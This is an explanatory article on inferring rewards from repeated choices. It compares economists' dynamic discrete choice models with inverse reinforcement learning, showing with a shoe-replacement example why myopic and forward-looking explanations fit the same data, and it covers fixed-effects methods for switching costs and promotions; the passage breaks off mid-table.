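# Separating Myopic from Forward-Looking Valuations When Inferring Rewards from Human Choices

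## What does it mean to infer a reward from someone's choices?

Economists and computer scientists often want to infer what a person values from a record of what the person did. They assume the person was trying to get as much as possible of some quantity, called the reward, and look for a reward that would make the recorded choices sensible. This is harder when choices have lasting effects, because the person may have picked an option for what it brings today or for what it makes possible later, and the record contains only the choice.

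The standard example is replacing a worn item. Someone who runs every day decides at the start of each month whether to keep their current shoes or buy a new pair. One month, the runner buys a new pair even though the old one is still serviceable. To an observer, this might mean that the runner dislikes running in worn shoes, or that the runner hardly minds the wear this month and is thinking of the months ahead. Economists call a person who weighs only the present myopic, and one who also weighs the future forward-looking. The distinction matters because the two kinds of runner would react differently if, for example, a manufacturer started making shoes that lasted twice as long.

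### A model of someone who chooses repeatedly

Both fields describe such a person with a Markov decision process. The *state* s is whatever affects the choice at the time, here how worn the shoes are. The *action* a is what the person does, here keep or buy. The *transition* probability p(s′|s,a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′ next month. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. The *reward* r(s,a) is what the action is worth to the person in the month of choosing. The *discount factor* δ, which ranges from 0 to just under 1, is the weight the person gives next month's value relative to this month's. If δ is 0.9, a reward twelve months away is worth 28% of what it would be worth today. If δ is 0, future rewards count for nothing and the person is myopic.

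The *value function* V(s) is the total discounted reward that the person can expect from state s onwards by choosing as well as possible. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + δ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The equation turns a problem with endlessly many months into a problem about one month. The person needs to compare only the present reward of each action, r(s,a), and its *continuation value* v, which is the second term in the brackets: the discounted value of everything expected to follow. V appears on both sides, but because δ is below 1 there is exactly one solution. Any first guess at V, put through the right-hand side again and again, converges to it.

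Taken literally, the equation implies that a person in a given state always does the same thing. People don't. Researchers therefore usually assume *softmax* choice, which economists know as the logit model. Write Q(s,a) for the total value of an action, its present reward plus its continuation value. Then the probability of choosing a in state s is

P(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/σ)

with the sum running over all available actions b. The number σ sets how random the choices are: near 0 the person almost always takes the best action, and at very large σ every action is about equally likely. The value function changes to match, with a smoothed version of the maximum in place of the maximum itself:

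V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s,b)/σ)

Suppose that shoes count as new at the first decision after a purchase and as worn from then on. The runner's reward for the month is 0 for keeping new shoes, −1 for keeping worn ones, and −2 for buying a pair, whatever the condition of the old one. Let δ be 0.9 and σ be 1. Solving the equations then gives a V that is 0.70 higher for new shoes than for worn ones, or 0.63 higher after discounting. For a runner in worn shoes, the present reward favours keeping by 1 and the continuation value favours buying by 0.63, so keeping is ahead by 0.37. The probability of buying is therefore 1/(1 + e^0.37), or about 41%. A myopic runner with the same rewards would consider only the present gap of 1, and would buy in 27% of such months.

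### Two fields, one formula

Economists arrived at these equations first. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied how Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin, decided each month which engines to replace. If Zurcher had optimised perfectly on mileage alone, he would have replaced every engine of a given type at the same mileage. He actually replaced them at anywhere from about 82,000 to 387,000 miles.

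Rust assumed that Zurcher knew things missing from the records, such as a driver's report that a bus was running smoothly, or that every service bay was full. This information raises or lowers the reward of each action by amounts called *taste shocks*. Zurcher sees the shocks and optimises, so his choices look random only to an outsider. Rust thought it inconsistent to add a random error to the predicted decision instead, since the model would then assume both that Zurcher optimises and that he departs randomly from the optimum. The softmax formula follows exactly if the shocks have a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like, and each month's shocks are independent of the last month's given the observed state. The independence assumption is a strong one. Rust tested it and found clear evidence against it for the newer buses, though not for a group of 37 older ones, and suspected that lasting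 differences between buses were the cause.

These are called *dynamic discrete choice* models. In a footnote, Rust described the task as the "inverse" of the usual engineering problem, which is to find the best replacement rule when the costs are known. Thirteen years later, Ng and Russell (2000) posed much the same problem for machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Reinforcement learning trains a machine to maximise a reward that someone has supplied, whereas their task was to extract the reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They had two uses in mind, teaching a machine a skill from an expert's example and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising.

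But human demonstrations are noisy, so a method that expects optimal behaviour runs into the same difficulty Rust had with the buses. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) introduced the solution that became widely used. It describes behaviour by *features*, which are things that can be counted, such as the number of months the runner spends in worn shoes and the number of pairs bought. Many patterns of random choice would reproduce the observed averages of these features. The method selects the pattern with the greatest entropy, meaning the least predictable one, because it assumes the least beyond what was observed. The entropy is called "causal" because it measures how unpredictable each action is given only what the person knows when taking it. Solving this problem gives each feature a weight, and the weighted sum of features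 serves as the reward. The resulting choice probabilities are softmax in total value, with the same smoothed value function as above.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, explains why two such different starting points lead to the same formula. A person who can see the taste shocks tends to pick an action with a favourable shock, so the chosen action's shock is above zero on average. With Gumbel shocks, that average is −σ log P(a|s) for action a. Averaged over actions, it equals σ times the entropy of the choice probabilities. The economist's average unseen reward is therefore equal to the computer scientist's entropy bonus. For the runner in worn shoes, it is 0.68 a month.

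The interpretations still differ. Economists assume that the person always takes the best action and that the observer lacks information. In the machine-learning version, the person gets a bonus for randomising, but Rawat and Rust say it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own behaviour. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) treats the bonus more as a modelling device that lets suboptimal actions count as random mistakes.

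That is harmless as long as the equations stay the same, but some meanings of "mistake" change them. An earlier method, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, applies the softmax formula to values from the original Bellman equation, as if the person erred this month but expected to choose perfectly from then on. For the shoes, with the same rewards and discount factor, it gives a 47.5% chance of buying instead of 41%, because this runner does not expect future months in which buying happens to be easy. An observer who assumes the wrong source of randomness will therefore misjudge the reward even with perfect records.

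The fields also use inferred rewards for different purposes. According to Rawat and Rust, economists mainly want to predict behaviour under conditions not yet observed. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied too little to show what a lower one would do. Economists estimated Danish car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated other rates. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning mostly want to build machines that act well without a hand-written reward. The method's largest published application, according to Rawat and Rust, inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

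*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the two literatures as almost identical in probabilistic structure and completely different in vocabulary. The main equivalents are these:

| Meaning | Economics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| What a choice is worth in its own period | per-period utility, flow payoff | reward |
| Weight on the next period (δ here) | β | γ, sometimes β |
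| Probability of each action in a state | conditional choice probability | policy |
| Rule linking total value to choice | multinomial logit | softmax |
| Why choices look random | shocks the observer cannot see | entropy bonus, or error |

### What choices can settle, and what more data cannot

A quantity in such a model is *identified* if the probabilities of the observable choices, together with the model's assumptions, leave only one possible value for it. This definition assumes we know the probabilities exactly, so whether a quantity is identified doesn't depend on sample size.

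In the shoe example, the runner buys with probability 41% in worn shoes and 20% in new ones. A thousand years of records would give an observer very precise estimates of those two probabilities, but no other information about the runner. A myopic runner for whom buying costs 1.37 instead of 2 would buy with exactly the same probabilities, so more records could not distinguish the two runners.

Both kinds of trouble turn up in the bus data. Few engines ran beyond 300,000 miles, so Rust's unrestricted estimates of the replacement rate at high mileage jumped about erratically. That was a shortage of data, and more buses would have cured it. The discount factor was another matter. Rust compared δ = 0 with δ = 0.9999 on 8,156 monthly observations, using the log-likelihood, a measure of fit on which higher is better:

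| Assumed shape of operating costs as mileage rises | Fit with δ = 0.9999 | Fit with δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −300.3 | −306.6 |
| Cubic curve | −296.5 | −296.4 |
| Any shape at all | −261.6 | −261.6 |

The forward-looking model fits better than the myopic one if costs are assumed to follow a straight line, but the two fit equally well if costs can take any shape. The evidence that Zurcher looked ahead therefore depended on the straight-line assumption as well as the records, and Rust concluded that the discount factor can't be inferred without prior knowledge of the reward's form.

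In the linear model for the newer buses, the estimated effect of mileage on monthly costs is about 23 times as large with δ = 0 as with δ = 0.9999, because a myopic Zurcher would replace engines as early as he did only if wear sharply raised his current costs. Rust rejected the myopic account partly because he found such steeply rising costs implausible, a judgement about buses that does not come from the choice data.

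In computer science, Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) calls a reward partially identifiable when the observations are equally compatible with a set of rewards, known as the feasible set. But treating the reward as a single unit is too coarse here, because choices may reveal only some of what an observer wants to know. The observer therefore needs to distinguish three targets.

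The most modest thing to infer is one part of the reward, such as the cost of wear. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) states that a quantity that depends on the reward can be identified without further assumptions if it is the same under every reward consistent with the choice probabilities. The cost of worn shoes meets this condition. It is 1 for both the forward-looking and the myopic runner, and an observer can recover it by comparing the odds of buying with worn shoes to the odds with new ones. The comparison works only because buying costs the same in both states and because worn shoes, in this example, never get any worse.

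To recover the whole reward, researchers must recover the cost of replacement and the cost of wear at every age. At best, they can recover these costs up to a choice of zero point and unit of measurement. Rust set the operating cost of a fresh engine to zero and needed the company's actual replacement cost, $9,499 for the newer buses, to express the other costs in dollars. Researchers need a further restriction even when they know δ. A common one, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* explains, is to fix the reward of one reference action in every state, for example by giving an outside option a reward of zero.

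The discount factor, δ, measures how far the person looks ahead. Rawat and Rust note that researchers often assume a value for it instead of estimating one. Even an observer who knows the exact cost of worn shoes cannot tell the runner with a δ of 0.9 from the myopic one.

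## Why can a myopic and a forward-looking explanation fit the same choices?

In the shoe example, a pair was either new or worn, and the observer could recover the cost of wear without knowing how far ahead the runner looked. When an item keeps getting worse for a while, as most do, the observer also can't recover part of the cost of wear, and a short calculation shows how much.

### Keep or replace

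Let the *duration* d be the number of months since the runner last bought a pair, so that d = 1 at the first decision after a purchase. The next month, d rises by 1 if the runner keeps the pair and returns to 1 if the runner replaces it. Keeping a pair at duration d brings a present reward of −f(d), where f is the *depreciation function*, the present reward lost by running in shoes that old rather than new ones. It follows that f(1) = 0.

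The cost of replacement, c, is the same at every duration. This suits shoes, since the shop charges the same price however worn the old pair is. It would not suit cars, because the owner usually trades in the old car and gets less for it the older it is.

The observer knows p(d), the probability that the runner replaces a pair of duration d. This also gives the log odds of keeping, D(d) = log[(1 − p(d))/p(d)], which are 0 when both actions are equally likely and positive when keeping is likelier. Under softmax choice, with σ set to 1 as the unit of measurement, the log odds equal the difference in total value between the two actions:

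D(d) = c − f(d) + v(d+1) − v(1)

Here v(d+1) is the continuation value of keeping the pair, which will be one month older, and v(1) is the continuation value of replacing it. A large loss from wear this month and a low value of owning an older pair next month both lower D(d), so either could explain a low D(d).

To separate the two, the observer needs the continuation values. Normally that would mean solving the Bellman equation for an assumed reward, but replacement offers a shortcut. By the softmax formula, log p(d) is the total value of replacing minus V(d), the value of being at duration d. The total value of replacing is −c + v(1), which is the same at every duration. Therefore

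V(d) = constant − log p(d)

A runner who seldom replaces pairs of a given age must place a high value on having them, and the formula quantifies that value. Since each action here determines the next duration, the continuation value v(d) is δV(d). *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2020) uses the same relation in a general model. One of its examples is Rust's bus engines, for which the value of replacing does not vary with mileage.

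Now substitute these values into the equation for D(d), and subtract the equation for duration d+1 from the one for duration d. The constants cancel, leaving

f(d+1) − f(d) = D(d) − D(d+1) + δ[log p(d+1) − log p(d+2)]

The observer can compute everything on the right except δ. For any δ from 0 to just under 1, the formula gives exactly one depreciation function. The replacement cost also depends on δ, with c = D(1) + δ[log p(2) − log p(1)].

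Each of these depreciation functions fits the replacement probabilities p(d) perfectly. The values V(d) calculated from those probabilities satisfy the Bellman equation for that δ, f and c, and the equation has only one solution. A runner with those preferences would therefore replace shoes with exactly the probabilities p(d).

### The same shoes at three discount factors

Suppose that shoes lose 0.5 of reward a month up to d = 3 and then get no worse. The runner's true δ is 0.9 and a new pair costs 1.73. Solving the model gives these choices:

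| Duration d | True f(d) | Probability of replacing p(d) | Log odds of keeping D(d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.222 | 1.253 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.500 | 0 |

At d = 3, the present reward favours keeping by 0.73 and the continuation value favours replacing by 0.73, so the runner is as likely to do one as the other. An observer has only the last two columns. Putting them into the formula with three different discount factors gives:

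| Assumed δ | f(2) − f(1) | f(3) − f(2) | Cost of replacing c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.753 | 0.500 | 1.253 |
| 0.5 | 0.612 | 0.500 | 1.518 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.730 |

All three rows produce the same replacement probabilities. The myopic row is easy to check by hand, because a myopic runner compares only present rewards. In the second month, keeping is worth −0.753 and replacing is worth −1.253, so keeping is ahead by 0.500, as it should be. In the third month, both are worth −1.253, which gives the 50% replacement rate.

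Between the first and second months, the log odds of keeping the shoes fall by 0.753. This drop measures how much worse keeping them becomes for the runner when they are one month older. Part of it is the extra discomfort now. The rest comes from starting next month at d = 3 instead of d = 2, which lowers the value of next month's position by 0.281 before discounting. The choices determine the total but not how it splits between now and later, which depends on δ. With δ = 0.9, the split is 0.500 now and 0.253 later. With δ = 0.5, it is 0.612 and 0.140, and with δ = 0 the whole drop comes from the present.

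By contrast, the step from the second month to the third is 0.500, its true value, whatever δ the observer assumes. This is because it is the last step before wear levels off.

In this example a myopic reading overstates the first step by half, but the error can be far larger for things that people replace rarely. When p(d) is small, D(d) is close to −log p(d). If p(d) also grows by the same proportion each period, the formula reduces to roughly (1 − δ) times the growth in log p(d). A myopic reading leaves out the factor 1 − δ, so if the true δ is 0.9, it makes wear look ten times as costly as it is. This probably helps explain why the myopic estimate of wear for Rust's bus engines, which Zurcher seldom replaced, was about 23 times the forward-looking one.

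Every row fits the reasonable assumption that shoes never get better with age, so that assumption can't help an observer choose between them. A stronger assumption is that shoes get worse by the same amount each month until they stop getting worse. Only the row with δ = 0.9 fits this, so the observer would get the right answer. But a second runner who really is myopic, with the preferences in the top row, would leave the same records, and the observer would still conclude that δ is 0.9, this time wrongly. The straight line in Rust's bus study worked the same way.

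Many researchers simply assume a δ such as 0.95. Here that would give a first step of 0.486, and the fit would still be perfect, so nothing would reveal the error. Taking δ from another study isn't safe either, because estimated discount factors vary substantially between settings and populations, as Abbring and Daljord point out.

### The general results

None of this is peculiar to shoes. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out exactly how much is missing in models with any finite number of states and actions. Their Proposition 2 lists what an observer must fix in advance:

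- the discount factor
- the probability distribution of the taste shocks
- the present rewards of one reference action, and the value of taking that action in the following period

Once these are fixed, exactly one set of rewards for the other actions matches the choice probabilities. If the observer fixes them differently, a different set matches the same probabilities equally well. Magnac and Thesmar connect this to Manski's 1993 proof that every forward-looking model has a myopic counterpart that predicts the same choices.

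Magnac and Thesmar prove the result for two periods and note that the proof extends to any finite number. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove a version that shows the mechanism well. Their proof starts in the final period. Nothing comes after it, so the log odds there equal differences in present reward, and the observer can calculate the rewards directly once the reference action's reward is set to zero. Those rewards determine the value of arriving in the final period in each state.

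The observer then moves back one period. Given the assumed δ, the future part of the log odds is now a known number, and subtracting it leaves the present reward. The same subtraction works in every earlier period, whether the assumed δ is right or wrong, so the choices never contradict a wrong δ. Abbring and Daljord state the corresponding result for problems without a final period: for each δ from 0 to just under 1, exactly one set of rewards fits the choices.

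In the shoe example, replacing is the reference action. The observer needed to know only that replacing costs the same at every duration, not how much it costs. A runner with a pair of duration d could plan to keep the pair this month and replace it next month, or to replace in both months. Magnac and Thesmar show that an observer who knows δ and the distribution of the shocks can always recover the difference in value between two plans of this kind, even without this assumption or any other knowledge of the reference action.

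For the runner, both plans end with a new pair at the same time. If replacing always costs c, the plans therefore differ only by this month's c − f(d), and the observer can infer f. If the cost of replacing varied with duration, next month's replacement would cost different amounts under the two plans, and the observer could not separate that difference from the effect of wear.

Rust had proved the consequence of dropping such an assumption in 1994, in a chapter of the *Handbook of Econometrics* that later papers cite for its Lemma 3.3. The result, which Rust (2003), in *Inverse Problems and Nonparametric Identification of Dynamic Structural Models*, restated with a short proof, holds even when the observer knows δ. Choice probabilities depend only on differences in total value between the actions available in a state. An observer can therefore add any number k(s) to the total value of every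 action in state s without changing the predicted choices. By the Bellman equation, the reward that produces these shifted values is

r(s,a) + k(s) − δ Σ p(s′|s,a) k(s′)

Since k can be any function of the state, infinitely many rewards fit. Computer scientists know this transformation as potential shaping.

Some of these rewards describe very different people. With δ at its true value of 0.9, we can choose k so that wear disappears from the reward of keeping. The resulting runner is as happy in old shoes as in new ones, but likes buying a new pair more as the old one ages, with a reward of −0.875 in the first month, 0.075 in the second and 0.575 from the third month on. The corresponding replacement probabilities are 0.222, 0.378 and 0.500. The records are consistent with this explanation, but the assumption of a constant replacement cost rules it out.

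Rawat and Rust give an even simpler case, in which the observer sets the reward of each action to the logarithm of its choice probability. For a runner with new shoes, the rewards are −0.251 for keeping them and −1.504 for replacing them. Every state then has a value of exactly zero, so there is no future value to discount, and the same reward fits the choices at every δ. But this reward explains nothing about the runner, because it only restates the choices.

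The remaining item on Magnac and Thesmar's list, the distribution of the taste shocks, also matters. With normal shocks instead of Gumbel ones, a myopic reading of the same three replacement rates would make the first step of wear 1.45 times the second, instead of 1.51 times. That change is small, but assuming less about the distribution can have a larger effect. Abbring and Daljord describe a result by Norets and Tang for models that assume a particular form for the reward, such as Rust's straight line. If the observer assumes only that the shocks are continuous and conditionally independent over time, every δ between 0 and 1 remains possible. The straight line therefore determines δ only when combined with a more specific assumption about the shocks.

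### Counting the unknowns

Roughly speaking, the observer always falls short because the model contains more numbers than the choice data supply. With |S| states and |A| actions, the data supply |S|(|A| − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. According to Rawat and Rust, the model behind them contains 1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A| numbers: the discount factor, the rewards left after fixing a reference action, and the transition probabilities.

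For shoes with three conditions (d = 1, d = 2, and d = 3 or more), the observer has 3 replacement probabilities and 22 unknowns. The observer knows that keeping a pair ages it by a month and that buying one resets the count, which gives the 18 transition probabilities. Four unknowns remain: δ, the cost of replacing and the two steps of wear. The observer is therefore one equation short. Tracking more conditions does not help, because each adds one replacement probability and one step of wear. If the cost of replacing may vary with duration, there are two more unknowns and the observer is three equations short.

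There is one equation too few to determine all four unknowns, but the second step of wear comes out the same for every δ. The other three unknowns remain in doubt, and counting equations and unknowns does not show which ones they are.

Abbring and Daljord also point out that, because of this surplus of unknowns, no data on choices and states could contradict the model without further restrictions on rewards. If the records showed runners replacing new shoes often and old ones hardly ever, the formula would return a depreciation function that falls with age, as though shoes improved with use, and the model would still fit perfectly. A good fit is therefore not evidence that people look ahead, or even that they are maximising anything.

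### Why more records do not help

More purchases would give the observer better estimates of p(1), p(2) and p(3), but even with their exact values, the formula does not determine δ.

In this model, the order in which a runner keeps and replaces shoes over a long history gives no further information for separating the two explanations. As Abbring and colleagues note, choice probabilities and transition probabilities together describe the whole process that generates the records. Suppose a runner starts with new shoes, keeps them for two decisions and replaces them at the third. The probability of that history is 0.778 × 0.622 × 0.500, or about 24%, for both the myopic and the forward-looking runner. Every other history, however long, is also equally likely for the two runners. The average life of a pair and the share of pairs that last beyond a year also follow from p(d). All of this assumes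 that runners with equally old shoes differ only in their passing taste shocks. Lasting differences that the observer cannot see would give histories more structure, but would also add unknowns.

Records from experiments could show which explanation is right. Rust shows that an observer who could run any experiment, including changing what people expect to happen, could recover both the discount factor and the rewards. For the shoes, one experiment is enough. Suppose a running club promises its members a new pair next month, whether or not they buy one now. Next month then starts at d = 1 either way, so the continuation values are equal and only present rewards affect the choice. Among members whose shoes are at d = 3, the myopic ones would still replace them at a rate of 50%, because they never considered next month. Members with a δ of 0.5 would drop to 40%, and members with a δ of 0.9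 to 33%.

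## What can pairs of choice histories reveal when people differ in ways we cannot see?

So far, the records have come from one runner or from many runners with identical preferences. The datasets economists use are different. Supermarket records, for example, cover thousands of households for a year or two, but each household buys a given product only a few times. The households also differ in lasting ways that aren't recorded. Some like a brand more than others do, and some think further ahead.

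### Why lasting differences cause trouble

An observer with decades of records from one runner could estimate that runner's replacement probabilities. A few purchases per person are not enough, so the observer has to pool records from different people, and the pooled records can mislead.

Suppose wear doesn't affect when runners replace their shoes. Everyone starts with a new pair, and each month half of the runners replace theirs with probability 60% and the other half with probability 10%. In the first month, 35% of runners replace their shoes. Those who still have their original pair after that are mostly infrequent buyers, so the replacement rate for original pairs drops to 25% in the second month and 18% in the third. An observer who assumed the runners were alike would conclude that shoes get better with age. If wear does make runners more likely to replace their shoes, the same sorting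 hides some of that effect.

*Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models* (Aguirregabiria, Gu and Luo, 2018) describes the problems with two obvious remedies. One is to estimate a separate taste for every person. With so few choices per person, these estimates are poor. Adding people doesn't improve them, because each new person adds another taste to estimate. The errors also carry over into the estimates of what everyone shares, such as the cost of wear.

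The other remedy is to assume a distribution of tastes, typically with a few types of people. The observer must also assume how these types relate to the state in which each record starts, since someone who enters the data with old shoes probably seldom buys. Aguirregabiria (2022), in *Dynamic demand for differentiated products with fixed-effects unobserved heterogeneity*, cites work by Simonov, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi on common assumptions about how records start. When these assumptions were wrong, they could bias an estimate by more than twice its true value, even with three or four years of shopping history.

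With *fixed effects*, the observer uses neither remedy and assumes nothing about how lasting differences between people are distributed or how they relate to the starting state. In the model of Aguirregabiria and colleagues, these differences include the discount factor δ, so each person may have their own.

Forward-looking choice makes fixed effects much harder to handle, because a lasting taste affects the continuation value as well as the present reward. The runner from the previous section has a δ of 0.9, gives up 1.73 of reward to buy a new pair of shoes, and loses 0.5 of reward a month until d = 3. Starting next month at d = 3 instead of d = 2 lowers this runner's continuation value by 0.25. A second runner has the same δ and the same wear but dislikes shopping, so buying a new pair lowers reward by 4 in all. The same difference in d lowers the second runner's continuation value by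 0.40, because someone who replaces shoes less often will wear the older pair for longer.

The two runners differ only in how much they dislike buying, but this also changes how much an extra month of age reduces their future payoffs. No simple formula splits the continuation value into a part for taste and a part for age. According to Aguirregabiria, this is why economists commonly believed that fixed effects could not work in forward-looking models.

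### Comparing histories instead of people

The method that got around this problem compares two histories that a person might have produced, selected so that the person's tastes affect both equally. David Cox worked it out for sequences of yes-or-no choices in 1958, before the problem arose, and Gary Chamberlain later developed it for economics.

Take a firm that decides each year whether to be active in a market, and suppose for now that it is myopic. Let a stand for how well the market suits this particular firm, which the observer does not know. Let s be the cost of entering plus the cost of leaving, which is the same for every firm. Under softmax choice, the log odds of being active are a for a firm that was inactive last year and a + s for one that was active. Now consider two histories for a firm that starts out inactive:

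- A: inactive, active, active
- B: active, inactive, active

Their probabilities are

P(A) = 1/(1 + e^a) × e^a/(1 + e^a) × e^(a+s)/(1 + e^(a+s))

P(B) = e^a/(1 + e^a) × 1/(1 + e^(a+s)) × e^a/(1 + e^a)

Both products have the same three denominators in a different order. The numerators multiply to e^(2a+s) for A and e^(2a) for B, so a cancels and P(A)/P(B) = e^s. Some firms are more likely than others to produce either history, but the ratio of the two probabilities is the same for every firm. Among firms with one of these two histories, a share of e^s/(1 + e^s) will have A. If the observer finds that 73% do, then s is about 1.

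A and B start and end in the same way and contain the same number of active years. Together, these three facts are a *sufficient statistic* for a, meaning that among histories that share them, the probability of each history no longer depends on a. A and B differ in how the active years are arranged. A firm with history A entered once, while a firm with history B entered twice and left once, and the extra moves cost s. The *conditional likelihood* method extends this comparison to all the histories in a dataset. It groups histories that have the same sufficient statistic and looks for the value of s that best predicts which history each firm has within its group.

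Aguirregabiria and colleagues point out that a sufficient statistic always exists, because the complete choice history is one. But people with the same complete history made the same choices, which leaves nothing to compare. The method therefore needs a summary of the history that controls for unobserved tastes while still leaving some variation in choices that depends on s.

The observer can also test this model, unlike the unrestricted one in the previous section. For firms that start active, the observer can compare "active, inactive, inactive" with "inactive, active, inactive". The log odds should again equal s. If they don't, some assumption is wrong, perhaps because the number of years in the market also matters.

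In practice, prices and other things also change over time. A price that changes between two periods changes the denominators, so they no longer cancel. *Panel Data Discrete Choice Models with Lagged Dependent Variables* (Honoré and Kyriazidou, 2000) gives conditions under which the method still works. The observer must rely on people whose price stayed the same over the relevant periods, or give more weight to those whose price hardly changed.

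The cancelling relies on the softmax formula. Aguirregabiria and colleagues cite a proof by Chamberlain that, in models with two options, the method works only with the distribution of shocks that produces this formula. The method also does not recover how tastes are distributed. Three yes-or-no choices can produce only eight histories from a given start, far too few to determine a distribution that could have any shape. Predicting how total demand would respond to a tax usually requires that distribution, although Aguirregabiria and Carro have shown that some average effects can be recovered without it.

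### Switching costs: a pair in which the future cancels

A forward-looking person's choice probabilities depend on each option's continuation value as well as its present reward. Aguirregabiria, Gu and Luo (2021, *Journal of Econometrics*) prove that a suitable summary can absorb these continuation values too. They assume that a person's lasting tastes add to the effects of past choices without changing them. This rules out, for example, someone who loves new shoes and also minds wear more than others do.

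Aguirregabiria's 2022 paper applies the idea to households that choose between brands. A household's payoff from buying brand j is its own lasting taste for j, minus the value it places on the money spent, minus a switching cost s(k,j) if it bought brand k last time. The switching cost could reflect habit or the effort of getting used to something new.

Lasting tastes can easily be mistaken for switching costs. Suppose that half of the households choose brand k 80% of the time and the other half choose brand j 80% of the time, whatever they bought before. On average, households that have just bought k buy it again 68% of the time, while those that have just bought j buy k 32% of the time. This difference looks like loyalty to the last brand, although there is no cost to switching in this example.

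To separate the two, the observer compares households that bought k, j, k, j with households that bought k, k, j, j. The first purchase only sets the starting point, which leaves three choices:

| | A = (k, j, k, j) | B = (k, k, j, j) |
|---|---|---|
| Brands chosen after the first purchase | j, k, j | k, j, j |
| Last brand at the time of each choice | k, j, k | k, k, j |
| Switches | k to j, j to k, k to j | k to j |

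Both households choose j twice and k once, so their tastes cancel. If wear plays no role, the continuation value depends only on the brand that the household has just chosen, so the continuation values cancel as well. The denominators depend on the last brand, which is k twice and j once in both histories. If prices stay constant, all that remains is the cost of the two extra switches in A:

log P(A) − log P(B) = −[s(k,j) + s(j,k)]

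If 200 households have history A and 800 have history B, the log odds are −1.39, so the two switching costs add up to 1.39. For the households with fixed tastes and no switching costs, each history has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 2.56%, whichever brand they prefer. Their log odds are therefore 0, which correctly implies that their switching costs add up to 0.

The observer learns only the sum of the two costs. Aguirregabiria shows that this would be true even if everyone were myopic and had the same tastes, because a high cost of switching from k to j looks the same as a weaker taste for j.

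The comparison works because next period's state depends on the household's current choice and nothing earlier. The continuation value of choosing j is then a fixed number for each household and acts like an additional taste for j. The observer can cancel it without knowing its size, and so does not need to assume a discount factor or solve a Bellman equation. But myopic and forward-looking households then produce the same log odds, so the pair can reveal part of the present reward but not how far ahead households look.

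Aguirregabiria shows that the method still works when households skip weeks between purchases, as long as the skipped weeks fall in the same places in both histories and the gap after the second purchase is as long as the gap after the third. This makes the method more useful, because few households buy detergent four weeks in a row. The original pair also remains valid when there is wear, because each purchase resets the duration to 1.

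A more serious limitation is that switching costs must be the same for everyone, or at least for everyone with the same observable characteristics, such as income. Kong, Dubé and Daljord, whose work Aguirregabiria discusses, let each consumer's switching cost differ in ways the observer can't see. Purchase records then narrow the effect of past purchases only to a range.

### Temporary promotions: a price change that leaves the future alone

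Measuring how much people care about price involves the same confound as wear. If the regular price of brand j falls, buying j becomes cheaper today, and being used to j also becomes more attractive, since j will probably stay cheap. A forward-looking household responds to both changes, but the observer sees only the total response.

Aguirregabiria's solution is to use temporary price changes. Many supermarket products alternate between a regular price and a promotion price. These two prices may stay the same for months, but each promotion is hard to predict and lasts at most a week. The key assumption is that a shopper who already knows both prices learns nothing about next week's prices from a promotion this week. Under this assumption, a promotion changes the present reward of buying but does not change any continuation value.

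Number the four purchases from 1 to 4, and let γ be the value of a dollar to the household. Suppose the regular and promotion prices stay the same from period 2 to period 4, and the same products are on promotion in periods 3 and 4. With p standing for price, the comparison between (k, j, k, j) and (k, k, j, j) now gives

log P(A) − log P(B) = −[s(k,j) + s(j,k)] + γ{[p₃(j) − p₂(j)] − [p₃(k) − p₂(k)]}

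The formula assumes the value of money is proportional to the amount. Aguirregabiria also allows other known functions, as long as the observer knows each household's income.

Households that faced constant prices reveal the switching costs, as before. If brand j was two dollars cheaper in period 2 only, the discount favours history A, in which the household buys j in period 2, over history B, in which it buys k in period 2 and j later. If the split between A and B changes from 200 and 800 to 300 and 700, the log odds rise by 0.54, so a dollar is worth 0.27.

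The strength of this argument depends on whether promotions are unpredictable. Aguirregabiria discusses a study by Liu and Balachander in which the chance of a promotion depends on how long ago the last one was. A shopper who sees a promotion today can then expect to wait for the next, so today's promotion affects the continuation value. The observer cannot hold the time since the last promotion constant, because it changes every week. The method would work again if the chance of a promotion stopped changing after a certain number of weeks.

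The model also cannot represent stockpiling. A household in the model can buy at most one unit at a time, but real shoppers often buy several bottles of detergent when it is cheap, to use later. Aguirregabiria lists stockpiling as a subject for further research.

### Wear: a pair in which the future stays

It would be convenient if some pair of histories did for wear what (k, j, k, j) and (k, k, j, j) do for switching costs. The natural candidate involves a single brand j, so that nobody switches. After an initial purchase of j, the two histories are:

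- A: n − 1 periods without a purchase, a purchase of j, then n + 1 periods without a purchase
- B: n periods without a purchase, a purchase of j, then n periods without a purchase

Both contain one further purchase and 2n periods without one, but the purchase comes one period earlier in A. Suppose that wear is linear, so that going without a purchase at duration d costs b × d, and that prices stay constant. The log-probabilities then consist of these parts:

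| | A | B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
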